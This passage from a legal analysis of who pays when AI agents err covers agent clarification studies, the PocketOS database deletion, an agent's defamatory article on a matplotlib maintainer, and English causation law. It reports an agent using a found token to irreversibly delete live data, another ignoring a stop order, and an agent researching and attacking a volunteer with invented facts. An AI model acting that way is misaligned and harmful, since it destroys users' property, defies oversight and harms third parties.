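In Ji and colleagues' tests, agents asked a question in between 1.7% and 44.5% of runs, depending on both the model and the harness. The same OpenAI model asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own harness and in 10.5% inside another company's. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user questions. If so, the company that assembles the agent has some control over whether it asks, even if another company trained the model.

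In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much a user's answers help agents complete tasks. They removed information from existing tasks to make 285 incomplete versions, and had a language model play a user who knew what was missing. The table gives their results for 100 tasks that require an agent to choose among many tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

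| Model | Runs with a question | Solved, full instruction | Solved, incomplete, no questions possible | Solved, incomplete, questions possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 100% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 93% | 44% | 65% |

The scores of 100% arose because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that three of the models could solve when fully informed. Asking helped less on other tasks. It added between 4 and 7 percentage points on office tasks in a simulated company. On programming tasks, it added 22 points for GPT-5.2 and nothing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely asked.

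Agents can also ask too much. Pu and colleagues had a language model review the questions, and it judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of the runs in which it asked any. Users who get many requests may also stop reading them. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Many of those approvals may be sensible, but when people approve almost every request, asking them gives limited protection against actions they should refuse.

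A business that deploys an agent can change how many questions the agent asks by adding a single sentence to its instructions. In one set of 300 runs, Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was waiting to answer, and it asked 266 questions. In another set, they told it that the user was very busy, that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, and that it should make reasonable assumptions about minor details. It asked 124 questions and gained less from asking. A deployer who tells an agent to limit its questions in this way has chosen more guessing in return for fewer interruptions, and a claimant could argue that this choice showed a lack of reasonable care.

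How often a model asks questions in one experiment is a poor guide to how often it will ask in another. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of its runs on the office tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports rates of 52% and 23% from 100 sessions per model on incomplete tasks from the same simulated company. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 32% to zero. The first question also tended to come late, after 43% of the agent's actions for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, when an agent may already have deleted something.

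Huang and colleagues' results suggest that questions help least when an instruction leaves out restrictions, which is also the most dangerous omission. Nobody answered the agents' questions in the tests, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result for the full instruction. When the goal was missing, this raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%. When the restrictions were missing, it raised the share of runs that respected them only from 4.7% to 9.4%, because the agents seldom asked. An agent without a goal gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but it can finish a task without knowing what is off limits.

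Telling a model to ask when in doubt may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted this way either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training models with one reward for asking at the right time and another for asking a useful question. Their work concerns questions with a correct answer, and it is less clear how to reward an agent for leaving somebody's videos alone.

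### What OpenAI tells its models

Developers also write down how they want their models to handle gaps in instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to consider which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It treats mistakes in carrying out a correctly understood task as a separate risk, to be reduced by measures such as limiting side effects and expressing uncertainty. This distinction is close to the one between a misreading and a slip.

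According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model working as an agent should fill in missing details on its own while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. This is a sensible aim, but it relies on the model to recognise when a wrong guess would be serious, and the agents in Ji and colleagues' tests were poor at that. None of those agents was a current OpenAI model, though, so the tests do not show how well the rule works today.

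A written rule of this kind, like Anthropic's warning at the launch of Cowork, is evidence that the company knew its model might misjudge what a user wants.

### The error in general and the error in particular

Most of these figures come from artificial settings, and some will already be out of date. Ji and colleagues switched off human approval and warn that their rates do not predict how often incidents happen when people review an agent's actions. Live systems also contain information that could help an agent identify the right object. The models Pu and colleagues tested have since been overtaken several times, and even the newest models Chen and colleagues tested are no longer the strongest available. Newer models did better in Chen and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 5 completed 41.1% of the tasks without causing the harm, against 26.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed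 44.7%, against 35.6% for GPT-5.5 Pro.

By late 2026, several research groups had measured how often agents act on the wrong object, cross unstated limits, or carry on when they should ask. They had also identified conditions that make these errors more likely, such as a vague reference to one of several similar files. A company that builds or deploys agents could therefore hardly claim to be unaware of the problem.

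Predicting a particular accident is much harder. Shapira and her colleagues were experts looking for trouble, but when they gave Ash a password to see whether it would reveal a secret to its owner, they ended up with a broken email set-up, a problem they weren't testing for.

Some specific errors turn up quickly when people search for them. Chen and colleagues allowed up to five rewrites of each ordinary task, and the agent finished the job but caused harm in 64.1% or 70.6% of the combinations of task and agent, depending on which model did the rewriting. Many of the errors they found in weaker agents also appeared in stronger ones that weren't used in the search. A developer could run a similar search before releasing a product and learn many specific ways its agent goes wrong, though never all of them. Negligence law and the development-risk defence may differ on how specific a company's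 knowledge must be before the company is held liable for the harm.

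## A coding agent deletes a company's database at PocketOS (2026)

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent used by PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's live database. PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. He was angry and did not yet know whether he would get the data back, so the post is partly a case against his suppliers. One of them, the cloud company Railway, later confirmed the main events.

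Railway stored the data. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, and it ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

### The deletion and the recovery

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system for testing changes before customers see them, when it ran into mismatched credentials. According to Crane, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. To do so it needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program give commands to an online service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent sent Railway one command, which deleted the live database in nine seconds.

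A person who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab acknowledges in Railway's reply to Crane, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the same command sent by a program took effect immediately and could not be reversed. The backups seemed to be gone too, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old.

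On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. His newest customers were still paying for PocketOS but no longer had accounts in its restored database.

The software may have been down for less than the 30 hours reported in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Crane's "30 hours" was the time between the deletion and his post, and by then he had restored the old backup and his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records. The missing records took longer to come back. Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had recovered them, according to Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Railway had separate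 off-site copies in case of disasters, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said that restoring the data took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reported that the data was restored "apparently in full". The publication had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. The lasting harm was a weekend of emergency work and whatever business PocketOS and its customers lost in the meantime.

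### What the agent was told

Crane's post does not quote the instruction that started the task, so it is hard to judge how broadly it could be read. He describes a routine job in the staging environment and is clear that nobody asked the agent to delete anything.

The agent also had general prohibitions, known mainly from the explanation it generated when Crane asked why it had deleted the data. One was "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" Another barred it from running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* describes these only as instructions the agent had "apparently" received. Crane says the rules in the explanation are consistent with Cursor's standard instructions and PocketOS's own.

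Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reported that the agent had ignored a ban on destructive commands. The ban as quoted covered only destructive commands in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The agent sent its command to Railway's storage service, so it did not break the rule read literally. But any competent programmer would see that a rule against wiping out code history applies even more strongly to wiping out a database. The ban on guessing is too broad if read literally, since an agent can hardly do anything without assuming something.

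The rules did not specify how to fix the credentials, whether the agent could delete things in the staging environment, or whether it could use a token it happened to find. They also did not require it to stop when it got stuck.

Abdelwahab's interpretation is that the agent saw deleting the volume as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. This is partly plausible, because data in a staging environment is often disposable and rebuilding a broken test system from scratch can be sensible. According to the agent's explanation, it guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and did not check. If so, it combined a drastic reading of the task with a factual mistake about what the volume contained. An agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence, however. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic,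 which may explain the apologetic tone.

Even if the explanation is accurate, the agent's reading was not reasonable. It used a token meant for other work to make a permanent change without checking what the change would affect. Under the American Restatement's test, a human agent's authority would cover acts incidental to the task, and this change is hard to describe as incidental to a routine task.

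The harm was not especially surprising either. Crane lists earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025 that an agent kept running commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug.

PocketOS is therefore partly a case of disobedience. The task did not specify a remedy, but the agent chose one that its general rules were plainly meant to prevent. The case is still relevant here because the dispute over who should pay would be much the same without those rules.

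Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, was involved in a similar event in December 2025, an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon attributed the outage to user error and access settings. The agent could still have made a bad decision, which broad permissions would have made more damaging. But Amazon had built the tool, used it and run the cloud service, so blaming the user did not shift the loss to another company. In the PocketOS case, three separate businesses had these roles. When Cooper told ABC News that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token, he was attributing responsibility for both the agent and the token to the customer.

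### Who pays under the contracts

When one business causes another a loss, any contract between them usually determines who pays. PocketOS used both Cursor and Railway on terms that put most of the risk on customers.

Cursor's *Terms of Service*, in a version dated after the incident, make customers responsible for "bearing all risks associated with" using the tool's suggestions, which include code, outputs and other functions. Under a separate clause, customers who turn on a feature that runs code without confirmation accept all the risks, including data loss. It is unclear whether PocketOS had turned it on. If it hadn't, it could argue that the agent should have waited for approval, but the terms would still limit damages. They exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and cap Anysphere's total liability at the customer's last six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater.

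Anysphere held this position before the incident. Its June 2025 terms made users bear all the risks of using Cursor's suggestions, according to Schneider (2025) in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*.

Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes the customer "responsible and liable for all uses" of the service that result from the access Railway provides. That wording would apply whether a person or a program sent the command. The customer must also make its own backups. If Railway fails to keep reasonable security safeguards and does not correct the problem or offer an acceptable plan within 30 days of a complaint, the customer's only remedy is to end the contract. PocketOS may have been on Railway's standard terms instead. Railway's summary of those terms, also called *Terms of Service*, lists caps on damages, compulsory arbitration and a duty to defend Railway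 against certain third-party claims.

If these terms are enforceable, PocketOS could recover very little from either company. Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but by the following week he and Railway were working together on improvements.

The rental firms' contracts were with PocketOS, so to claim against Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway they would probably have to rely on negligence. Negligence law seldom compensates pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from personal injury or property damage. The EU's product liability rules would not cover the loss of data used professionally. The firms' claims against PocketOS would depend on its terms with them. If PocketOS had promised them more than its suppliers had promised it, it would have to cover the difference.

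None of this depends on whether the deletion was foreseeable. Anysphere's exclusion of indirect losses applies even if somebody had warned the company that such losses were possible. A supplier with an enforceable clause like that has little need to argue that the agent's choice was an intervening act or that nobody could have discovered the defect.

### Terms at AWS, Docker and JPMorgan

Other companies have similar terms. AWS's *Customer Agreement* makes customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, except to the extent that AWS caused it by breaching the agreement. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes the software company Docker, which disclaims all liability for anything an AI agent does, produces or fails to do.

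PromptArmor also quotes the 2026 terms of use of Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank. A client who lets an agent use Chase's services is responsible for its actions and errors even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". In agency law, by contrast, a principal can usually refuse a transaction that the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority to make. Under Chase's clause, the client bears the loss whether the agent obeyed, disobeyed or did something that the instruction left open.

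Chase also requires agents to identify themselves, label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked if they are human, and it can cut off their access. JPMorgan's payments business has been cautious about purchases by agents too. American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* says that adding another party to a transaction complicates decades-old liability models.

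American lawyers disagree about how much of this risk a bank can leave with its customers. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) considers it largely settled that customers who share their login details with another person or an AI agent are liable for the resulting payments, unless they had told the bank they were withdrawing permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. Federal rules can make banks liable for unauthorised or incorrect electronic transfers from consumer accounts, but Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a consumer has authorised a purchase made by an agent. If not, banks could end up unintentionally insuring their customers' agents. Those rules protect consumers, so a business like PocketOS would have to rely on other protections.

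### Should the customer bear the loss?

The main argument for these terms is that the customer sets the permissions. Crane created the token and left it where the agent could find it. PocketOS could also have kept a recent backup with another company, which would have reduced the damage from any deletion. PocketOS knew far better than its suppliers what a Saturday without reservations would cost. Anysphere sells subscriptions to people whose possible losses vary enormously, and if it had to cover those losses, it would presumably charge more or refuse some customers. Anysphere says in its terms that it would not offer the service on the same basis without the limits on liability.

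However, Crane had less control than this suggests. He says he didn't know that a token for managing domains could delete live data, and complains that every Railway token had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project. But he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* says that Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data but could do nothing.

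A small company also has little chance of changing a supplier's standard terms. Cursor's terms do not apply to work covered by a separate master agreement with Anysphere, but a business needs some bargaining power to get better terms that way. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, lists Cursor's clause on automatically running code as a departure from the industry standard. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as advertising "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from destroying live systems. Customers may reasonably give an agent more freedom because of such a feature, then find that the contract leaves them with the loss when the feature fails.

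Courts don't enforce every disclaimer. In England, for example, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires many exclusions in standard business terms to be reasonable, and courts consider the parties' bargaining strength when deciding whether they are. But a small company might spend more on finding out whether a clause is valid than it lost.

Disclaimers this broad also weaken a supplier's incentive to fix problems that its customers can't. PocketOS depended on Railway to add a delay to the delete command. Railway already had a delay in its dashboard, and extended it to commands sent by programs within days of Crane's post, which had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April. Cooper said the improvements were already in development, so the publicity may only have sped them up. Either way, the prospect of paying damages probably had little to do with the change.

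The exception in AWS's agreement is a more defensible way to divide the risk, because the customer is responsible for its own account but not for losses that AWS causes by breaking its promises. Under the same exception, PocketOS would be responsible for the token and the missing backup, and Railway for any breach of its duty to protect the data. PocketOS's protection would depend on what Railway had promised, and a supplier that writes its own terms can promise very little.

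## An agent publishes an attack on a software maintainer (2026)

In February 2026, an AI agent published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib. People download matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, about 130 million times a month. Unlike PocketOS, which had contracts with its suppliers, Shambaugh had no contract with anyone involved.

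The agent went by MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the framework behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code, it proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. Matplotlib's maintainers accept new code only if a human takes part and can show they understand it, so Shambaugh closed the proposal. He adds in his series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that he had set the task aside for beginners to learn on. The maintainers later decided the gain in speed was not worth having.

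The agent responded with an article of about 1,100 words, "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It then linked to the article under the closed proposal and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder" (quoted in Willison, 2026). In the article, the agent accused Shambaugh of prejudice and hypocrisy and speculated that he felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom". According to Shambaugh's first post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the agent had also searched the internet for personal information about him and presented invented details as true. The agent later apologised, but the article stayed online.

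### What the operator had told the agent

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. Its job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator also told it to create a website, blog frequently about its work and document its dealings on GitHub, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator says they did not order the attack or read the article before it was published.

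The agent's personality came from a file called SOUL.md, which the operator published. OpenClaw agents read this file at the start of every session, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by Bau Lab, a research group that runs several of them. Some lines in the operator's file match the article much better than others.

| Line in SOUL.md | Support for the article | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't stand down" | The agent should push back against humans who "bully or intimidate" it | It applies if the agent is right, and closing a proposal under an existing policy is not bullying |
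| "Have strong opinions" | The agent should prefer a firm view to a balanced one | The explanation concerns how an assistant answers questions |
| "Call things out" | The agent should criticise bluntly | The explanation concerns warning the user, and prefers "charm over cruelty" |
| "Champion Free Speech" | The agent should value publishing controversial views | A right to speak is not a reason to attack anyone |
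| "Don't be an asshole" | None | Most people would take this to rule out a personal attack on a volunteer |
| "Everything else is fair game" | The agent may do whatever the file does not forbid | It covers only what is left after the rules against being an asshole and leaking private information |

Together with the order to blog, these lines support a combative post about the rejected proposal, and probably one that named the person who rejected it, but they do not support inventing facts about him. Defamation law mainly covers false statements of fact, so the part of the article most likely to be unlawful is the part the instructions support least.

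A personality description is also harder to interpret than a task. Ji and colleagues' tests check for a missing operation, object or scope, but a personality description like SOUL.md would not contain any of these. It set out how the agent should behave in every situation, including ones the operator had never thought about.

It is also unclear who wrote all of the file. OpenClaw's default version includes text inviting the agent to update it, and the operator did not know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had appeared or changed. Shambaugh thinks that misspelt lines such as "Your a scientific programming God!" sound human. Lord Chelmsford's rule in *Ireland v Livingston* makes the person who chose unclear words bear the consequences, which helps little if the agent chose them. But someone who lets software rewrite its own instructions without checking the result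 has little ground to complain about the wording.

All this assumes that the operator told the truth. The agent was active for 59 hours with no long break and published the article eight hours in, which Shambaugh takes as good evidence that it was working by itself. He later put the odds at 75% that the agent acted without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and 5% that a human wrote the article while posing as an agent. Willison finds the autonomous version believable but notes that it is very easy to prompt an agent to do this. If the operator did order the article, the law can readily hold them responsible, as it would someone who hired a ghostwriter to defame a rival.

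### Who published the article?

In England, someone suing for defamation must show that a statement would lower them in the eyes of others, that it referred to them, and that the defendant published it to someone else. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013 also requires that the statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part II* (2025), the Act applies to those who publish AI output much as it does to human authors. An English court might never hear Shambaugh's case. If the operator lives abroad, Shambaugh would have to show that England was clearly the best place to sue.

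The article named Shambaugh, and many people read it. Serious harm would be harder to prove. In his first post, Shambaugh called the attack "ineffectual". In his second, he called it effective, because about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. In his third, he wrote that his own account had contained the damage for now. Enyo Law reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce considers context relevant here, including clear warnings that AI generated the words and may have made things up. The article complained in the first person about how people treat AI agents, so readers could guess that an AI agent had written it.

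The next step is to identify a publisher, and the Taskforce changed its mind on this point. Its January 2026 draft distinguished primary publishers, who create defamatory material, from secondary publishers, who spread what others created and have some statutory protection. The Taskforce doubted that the creator of an autonomous AI system was a primary publisher of the system's output. It also reasoned that the statement had to be made "by or on behalf of" a legal person, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI & liability* (2026) explains, and expected most claims over false AI statements to be for negligence instead. A negligence claim would have been little use to Shambaugh, because negligence law rarely compensates damage to reputation alone.

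The Taskforce dropped the distinction between primary and secondary publishers in its final statement of July 2026. It now asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), which calls this perhaps the most significant change from the draft. The Taskforce thinks a person is more likely to meet the test if they manually review the output before it is published, or deliberately use AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business. The statement doesn't bind any court, but it is likely to carry weight because the Taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges (5RB, *'Liability for AI Harms' Legal Statement published*, 2026).

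The new test suits this case better than the old one, which depended on finding a human creator, but it still leaves the operator's position uncertain. The operator did not review the article and was running an experiment, not a business. But they had told the agent to blog and to answer people without asking, which looks a lot like authorising publication. It is unclear whether such general permission is enough. In *Bunt v Tilley* (2006), the High Court required knowing involvement in publishing the relevant words, and held that internet providers were not liable for messages that merely passed through their systems. The operator did much more than that by having the website built and deciding what kind of thing should go on it.

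The Taskforce's approach to review also gives operators an incentive not to check what their agents write. According to Enyo Law, the Taskforce considers anyone who manually reviews AI output before publication liable as an editor. This makes an operator who reads the drafts easier to sue than one who tells the agent not to ask, just as the majority's test in *Quoine* favoured a firm that never checked its software. Courts could reduce this advantage by treating the instruction "you respond, dont ask me" as authorising whatever the agent then published.

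### The developer, the software and the host

The companies behind the models are less promising defendants. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the Taskforce's view that even a developer that only licensed its model could be a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. A developer could perhaps have cut off this agent's access to its model, but it could not have removed the article from GitHub. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh would first have had to find out which model wrote the article.

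OpenClaw's makers wrote the default lines about having opinions and being resourceful before asking. They had no other part in this publication and could not have stopped it, because the software is free and runs on other people's machines. A product liability claim under the new EU directive would fail before their role was considered, because the directive does not cover damage to reputation.

GitHub hosted the article. In *Tamiz v Google* (2013), the Court of Appeal accepted that a company hosting a blog might become a publisher if it left defamatory material up after a complaint, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Can Google be sued for the content of blogs on its platform?* (2013). Tamiz still lost, because any damage to his reputation over such a short period was trivial. Shambaugh would also struggle to blame GitHub for keeping the article up, because he asked it not to delete the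 agent's account, to preserve a public record.

Website operators also have a defence under section 5 of the 2013 Act if they can show they did not post the statement. They can lose this defence if the claimant could not identify the poster, sent a complaint, and got no proper response. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin point out that it is unclear who, if anyone, counts as the "poster" of an AI-generated statement.

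American law protects hosts more strongly. Under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat a provider or user of an online service as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". That would almost certainly protect GitHub. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) considers section 230 unlikely to protect AI companies, because their programs compose the text instead of quoting someone else's site. The operator would face a similar objection, because they would have to argue that their own agent counted as "another" content provider.

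### Fault in English and American law

English law does not ordinarily require a libel claimant to prove fault. In *Hulton v Jones* (1910), a newspaper printed a comic story about an invented churchwarden called Artemus Jones. A real barrister of that name sued and won, although the newspaper said it had never heard of him. Under that approach, it would not matter that the operator had never heard of Shambaugh.

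Fault is still relevant to the defences. Section 1 of the Defamation Act 1996 protects a person who was not the author, editor or commercial publisher of a statement, took reasonable care over its publication, and had no reason to believe that they were contributing to a defamatory statement. The operator could argue that software wrote the article, nobody edited it, and they don't publish for a living. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, the Taskforce finds it unclear how this defence applies to AI-generated content. If it does apply, the operator's liability would depend largely on what they had reason to expect.

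Other defences are hard to apply here. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that several common ones will not be available for wholly AI-generated statements that no human reviewed. The honest opinion defence suggests why. It fails if the claimant proves that the defendant did not hold the opinion, and an operator who hadn't read the article had no opinion about Shambaugh's insecurities.

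In the United States, a defamation claimant must prove a false statement of fact and some degree of fault. Much of the article would not count as a false statement of fact. The agent introduced its theory of Shambaugh's motives with "Here's what I think actually happened", which most readers would take as opinion. The invented details are a better basis for a claim, if they were damaging enough.

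The degree of fault a claimant must prove depends on who the claimant is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials, and later public figures, have had to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, because *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) let states set a lower standard than *Sullivan*'s as long as they required some fault. Shambaugh counts himself among the "common people". A defendant might argue that Shambaugh had become a public figure in the debate about AI and open-source software, although the attention the article itself brought him should not count.

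The choice of standard could decide the case. Under the stricter one, the operator must have known the article was false or been reckless, which here means having serious doubts about its truth. An operator who had not read the article could not have known it was false and would probably escape liability. Under a negligence standard, a court could ask the more useful question of whether it was careless to let an agent publish articles about real people with nobody checking them.

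### Finding the operator

When Shambaugh wrote his first post, he thought it was impossible in practice to find out whose computer such an agent was running on. OpenClaw's users do not have to register, and this operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. Shambaugh later found a few clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

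A court could probably have got further in identifying the agent's owner. English judges can order a company involved in someone else's wrongdoing to disclose that person's identity, and an American claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records. GitHub would have had some information about the account, and any company that charged the owner for using its model would have had payment details. But American courts generally want evidence that a claim has merit before they unmask an anonymous speaker, and an article that is mostly opinion is not an ideal basis for a claim. The legal fees could easily exceed the damages. Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

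An operator's anonymity can also make it easier to sue others, such as the host. Section 10 of the 2013 Act prevents claims against anyone other than the author, editor or commercial publisher, unless it is impractical to sue one of those three.

### What the operator could have expected

The operator set up an agent to write publicly about its dealings with other people's projects, then chose not to read what it wrote. Open-source maintainers often reject proposals, so an agent told to push back, hold strong opinions and blog about GitHub was likely to criticise a maintainer by name eventually. Language models also often invent details. The operator could have foreseen these risks without knowing that Shambaugh would be the target, and could easily have held back posts about named people until someone had read them. Shambaugh could have avoided the article only by making an exception to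 his project's policy.

In the operator's favour, the aim was to fix bugs, and the file is fairly mild. Shambaugh calls it unremarkable and saw none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. If the agent itself added the most combative lines, the operator did not choose them. Shambaugh believed that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such an article if someone asked on their websites, so the operator might have expected the same of the models they used. Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside a laboratory, and he said OpenClaw had been available for only about two weeks.

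These points are more persuasive about the retaliation than about the falsehoods. In early February 2026, few people would have predicted that a coding agent would research a volunteer and publish a theory about his insecurities. It was much easier to predict that an unsupervised language model would publish something untrue about somebody. The Taskforce's view of causation also depends on whether acts "of the kind in question" were foreseeable, so it matters a great deal how broadly a court describes the kind. Later operators will find it harder to claim that they could not have foreseen such an attack, because the press covered this one widely.

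The operator's conduct after publication is the hardest to defend. The agent told them about the negative reaction to its comment and the linked article, and they replied, "you should act more professional". They kept the agent running for six days and have not explained why. If a company that hosts strangers' blogs can become a publisher by ignoring a complaint, a court could reasonably decide that a person who controls the blog and knows one of its articles has caused trouble can become one too. By then the operator could have read the article and removed it, whatever they had expected beforehand.

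## Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain of causation in English law

The operator who left MJ Rathbun unsupervised could admit to carelessness and still argue that the agent made the decision to attack Shambaugh. The laptop's owner could argue the same about the deleted videos. English judges sometimes accept this argument when a person made the later decision. They call such a decision an intervening act, and American lawyers call it a superseding cause.

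No English court seems to have decided a negligence claim over an AI failure, so the best guide is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026. The statement binds no court, and Mills & Reeve note that the Taskforce tells readers not to treat it as legal advice. But English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

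Lavy, who led the drafting, said the team had "deliberately avoided expressing an opinion of what the law should be", the Law Gazette reports. That was difficult because, with no decisions on AI to describe, the drafters had to reason from cases about people.

### When a person's decision breaks the chain

In *The Oropesa* (1943), two steamships collided. The captain of the badly damaged *Manchester Regiment* sent most of his crew to the other ship, the *Oropesa*, then set out for it himself in a lifeboat with 16 men to discuss how to save his ship. The lifeboat overturned in a heavy sea and nine men drowned, including the sixth engineer. His parents sued the owners of the *Oropesa*, who argued that the captain's decision to launch the boat had caused the death.

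The Court of Appeal held the *Oropesa*'s owners liable, even though a court had put only a fifth of the blame for the collision on their ship. The other ship's captain had made a reasonable decision in an emergency created by the collision. Lord Wright said that to break the chain there must be "something unwarrantable, a new cause which disturbs the sequence of events".

Unlike the captain, who was trying to save lives and property, the people whose acts mattered in the House of Lords case *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970) were stealing a boat. Seven boys from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, were on a training exercise on Brownsea Island. Their three officers had orders to keep them under control but went to bed. The boys took a yacht, ran it into another, and then boarded and damaged the second yacht, whose owners sued the Home Office.

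Before any trial of the facts, the House of Lords decided that the officers could owe the yacht's owners a duty of care. Lord Reid also considered whether the boys' conduct broke the chain. He said that if every link between the carelessness and the damage is inanimate, the defendant is liable as long as the kind of damage was foreseeable. If one link is a human act, that act must have been "something very likely to happen". A foreseeable possibility is not enough, just as winning the lottery is a foreseeable result of buying a ticket but not a probable one.

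The boys' conduct met this stricter test because all of them had criminal records, five had escaped from borstals before, and the harbour was full of boats. It made no difference that taking the yacht was a crime. Lord Morris put more weight on the officers' right to control the boys, and called the risk "glaringly obvious".

Lord Reid's test has not satisfied every judge. In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), a council's contractors broke a water main, which undermined Mrs Lamb's house. The tenant left, squatters moved in, and the damage and thefts came to nearly £30,000. The trial judge found that squatters were foreseeable but not likely, and refused to make the council pay for what they did. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision, though its three judges gave different reasons. Lord Denning thought that Lord Reid's test would make defendants pay too often. Lord Justice Oliver suggested that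 a court might sometimes require the acts of strangers outside the defendant's control to be almost inevitable before holding the defendant liable for them.

### The purpose of the rule

The House of Lords' decision in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998), usually cited as *Environment Agency v Empress Car*, also concerned control over strangers. The company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a Welsh river. A low wall around the tank would have contained a spill, but the company had run a pipe from the tank to a drum outside the wall. The tank's tap had no lock. On 20 March 1995 somebody opened it, and the tank emptied into the drum, which overflowed into the yard, and the diesel ran into the river.

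Nobody found out who had done it. The company had local opponents, and a public inquiry into a disputed footpath was due to start the next day. The company said that the stranger, not the company, had caused the pollution, but the House of Lords upheld its conviction.

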